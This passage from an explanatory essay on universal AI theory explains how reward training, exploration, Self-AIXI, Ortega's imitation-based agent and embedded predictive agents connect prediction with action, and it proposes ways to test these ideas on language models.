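where R is the reward for the attempt, b is the average reward, and π<sub>φ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the model gave to its action after the history h<sub>t</sub>. Without the factor R − b, this is the rule for pretraining, which makes every recorded token more probable. With it, attempts that do better than average become more probable and worse ones become less so.

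Training on reward can correct delusions without an explicit theory of cause and effect. An imitator that keeps pulling a bad slot machine wins less than average, so training makes that behaviour rarer. The reward depends on what the model's own choices caused, not on what the same choices would have revealed if an expert had made them.

Reinforcement learning can also teach actions that an expert never needs. Suppose that the prize scores 1 and the frog −1, and that a player can peek into one of the two boxes but loses 0.1 for doing so. The expert already knows where the prize is and never peeks, so an imitator doesn't peek either and averages zero. A player who peeks first gets 0.9 every time. AIXI would find this by planning, as soon as it knew the rules. A model can learn it from reward only if it sometimes peeks during training. If it peeks with probability 1 in 1,000, it will do so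 about ten times in 10,000 games, and training can reinforce the habit. Pretraining helps because people in other texts often look before they choose, so the model starts with some tendency to peek.

A trained model still plans very differently from AIXI, which uses its predictor to search all possible futures at every decision. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the usual training of language-model agents uses the predictor as little more than a starting point for the policy, then adjusts the policy according to what worked in the past. The model may have learned to consider consequences in its written reasoning, and may write a search program as Astra did. But it does these things only when training has made them likely, and it considers only a few futures.

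Unlike AIXI, a language model usually receives no reward after training. OpenAI notes that models playing ARC-AGI-3 don't have access to ARC Prize's scoring method or to their score during the game. AIXI would have nothing to maximise there unless someone defined a reward, such as one point for each completed level. Language models try to complete the levels anyway, because training has given them a tendency to finish tasks. Developers also reward many different things during training, including correct answers and responses that people prefer, so the resulting tendencies need not all serve to maximise a single quantity.

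These tendencies can include exploration, though text prediction on fixed records doesn't reward it. The best example in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* is the Adaptive Agent, which DeepMind presented in 2023. It is a large transformer-based agent, not a language model, and it learned by reinforcement on a vast number of automatically generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. When it faces a new task, it has to work out what to do from the rewards alone. Its weights stay fixed, but it remembers its earlier attempts and adapts within a handful of tries. The review describes it as adapting about as fast as people do, whereas conventional reinforcement learning takes millions of steps.

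The Adaptive Agent is closer to AIXI than a chatbot is in that it uses rewards to change its behaviour while in use. It also shows that a network can learn to explore and adapt without exhaustive planning. The test tasks were new but came from the same kind of simulated world as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that the agent would explore sensibly in a very different one.

### Theories that connect prediction with action

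Three theories try to explain how an ideal predictor could become an ideal agent. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt and colleagues replace most of AIXI's planning with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a Bayesian mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture ζ over policies, with which it predicts its own future actions. It then chooses

$$\arg\max_a\;\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a).$$

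Q is the expected future reward in environment ν if the agent takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. The agent averages Q over all policies and environments, using their weights ω and w given the history h. It searches for the best action only one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as it predicts.

Tiger, the game with two doors, shows how this can replace a deep search. As before, the gold is worth 10, the tiger −100 and listening −1. The agent knows the rules and plays many rounds. The table gives the expected reward for opening the more promising door and for listening again, which depends on what the agent predicts it will do later in the round.

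| Predicted later behaviour | No evidence: open / listen | One sound ahead: open / listen |
|---|---|---|
| Always open a door | −45 / −7.5 | −6.5 / −7.5 |
| Listen without evidence, otherwise open | −45 / −7.5 | −6.5 / +2.1 |
| Listen until two sounds ahead | −45 / +4.0 | −6.5 / +5.0 |

In the first row, the agent expects to open a door on its next move whatever happens. Listening is already better when the agent has no evidence, so it starts to listen, and its policy mixture learns to predict this. The second row then applies, and there listening is also better when the agent is one sound ahead. Once the agent has learned to predict that too, it has a good strategy, though it never compared more than its next two options.

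Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between AIXI and Self-AIXI shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that the true environment and Self-AIXI's own policy are among the hypotheses. It also needs a condition on how the agent values actions it wouldn't normally take, which they call plausible but don't prove. The proof doesn't guarantee how quickly the gap closes, and both universal mixtures are incomputable. An agent that converges to AIXI can also inherit its problems, including the timid behaviour that a dogmatic prior produces. In small experiments, a computable version of Self-AIXI outperformed a similar version of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

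Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts resembles this process, since the model gradually learns to predict its own improved behaviour. But a language model usually samples an action from its predictions without first comparing the values of the possible actions. To test whether Self-AIXI describes a real model, researchers could stop the model halfway through a task and ask for its chance of success after each possible next step. They could then check these estimates by letting the model continue many times from each step. The theory would fit if the estimates were accurate, the model usually chose the best step, and its predictions of its own behaviour stayed accurate as it improved. The last condition is harder to meet when the weights are frozen, because the model can then learn only within its context.

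Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, instead applies his earlier point about interventions to Solomonoff induction. His agent has a universal mixture over programs that generate complete histories of actions and observations. It samples its next action from this mixture, but updates the programs' weights only when the world responds. Ortega compares this to learning to cook with a chef, where the learner tries a step and the smell, colour and taste of the food show whether it worked. Reward can be one of these responses, but the theory doesn't require it.

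The main result resembles Solomonoff's convergence theorem. The total expected divergence between the agent's actions and those it should imitate is finite, so the expected number of large departures is also finite. The 2026 review notes that nobody has tested the proposal empirically, and that training a network this way would require an environment where the network can intervene.

A simple first test, based on the slot machines, would give a language model two prompts containing the same losing pull on machine 3. In one, an expert who knew which machine was best chose machine 3, and in the other, the model chose it without knowing. The model should put the probability that machine 3 is best at about 33% in the first case and 8% in the second. A reasoning model might get this right when the prompt explains who chose. A harder test would leave the model's own earlier pulls in a long context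 without any explanation, then check whether repeated losses on a machine make the model more or less confident that it is the best one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by contrast, treats an agent's own actions as evidence. Its agents predict their actions and observations together, using a single mixture over universes that contain the agents. This matters when an agent meets others like it. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention does better by refusing, whatever it thinks the other will do. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. If the two choices match with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and refusing is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating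 is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The imitator with the boxes is still wrong. Two copies choose alike because they run the same program, but a random guess has no connection to where someone hid the prize. An agent that learns about itself could discover this after getting a few frogs, as long as one of its hypotheses is that its guesses are uninformed. The theory guarantees accurate predictions only if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. This is hard because a hypothesis about the universe must then describe an agent that is itself considering such hypotheses. The paper solves the problem with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

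GPT-style models predict their own text and other people's in a single stream, which is why the paper considers its theory relevant to them. To apply it, researchers would have to show that a model still predicts its own behaviour accurately after reinforcement learning, and that it bases its choices on those predictions. They could have a model play against a copy, vary the probability that the two choose alike, and see whether the model starts to cooperate when that probability reaches about 71%. A model could repeat standard arguments about the original dilemma from its training text, so the test would need an unfamiliar game with the same structure.
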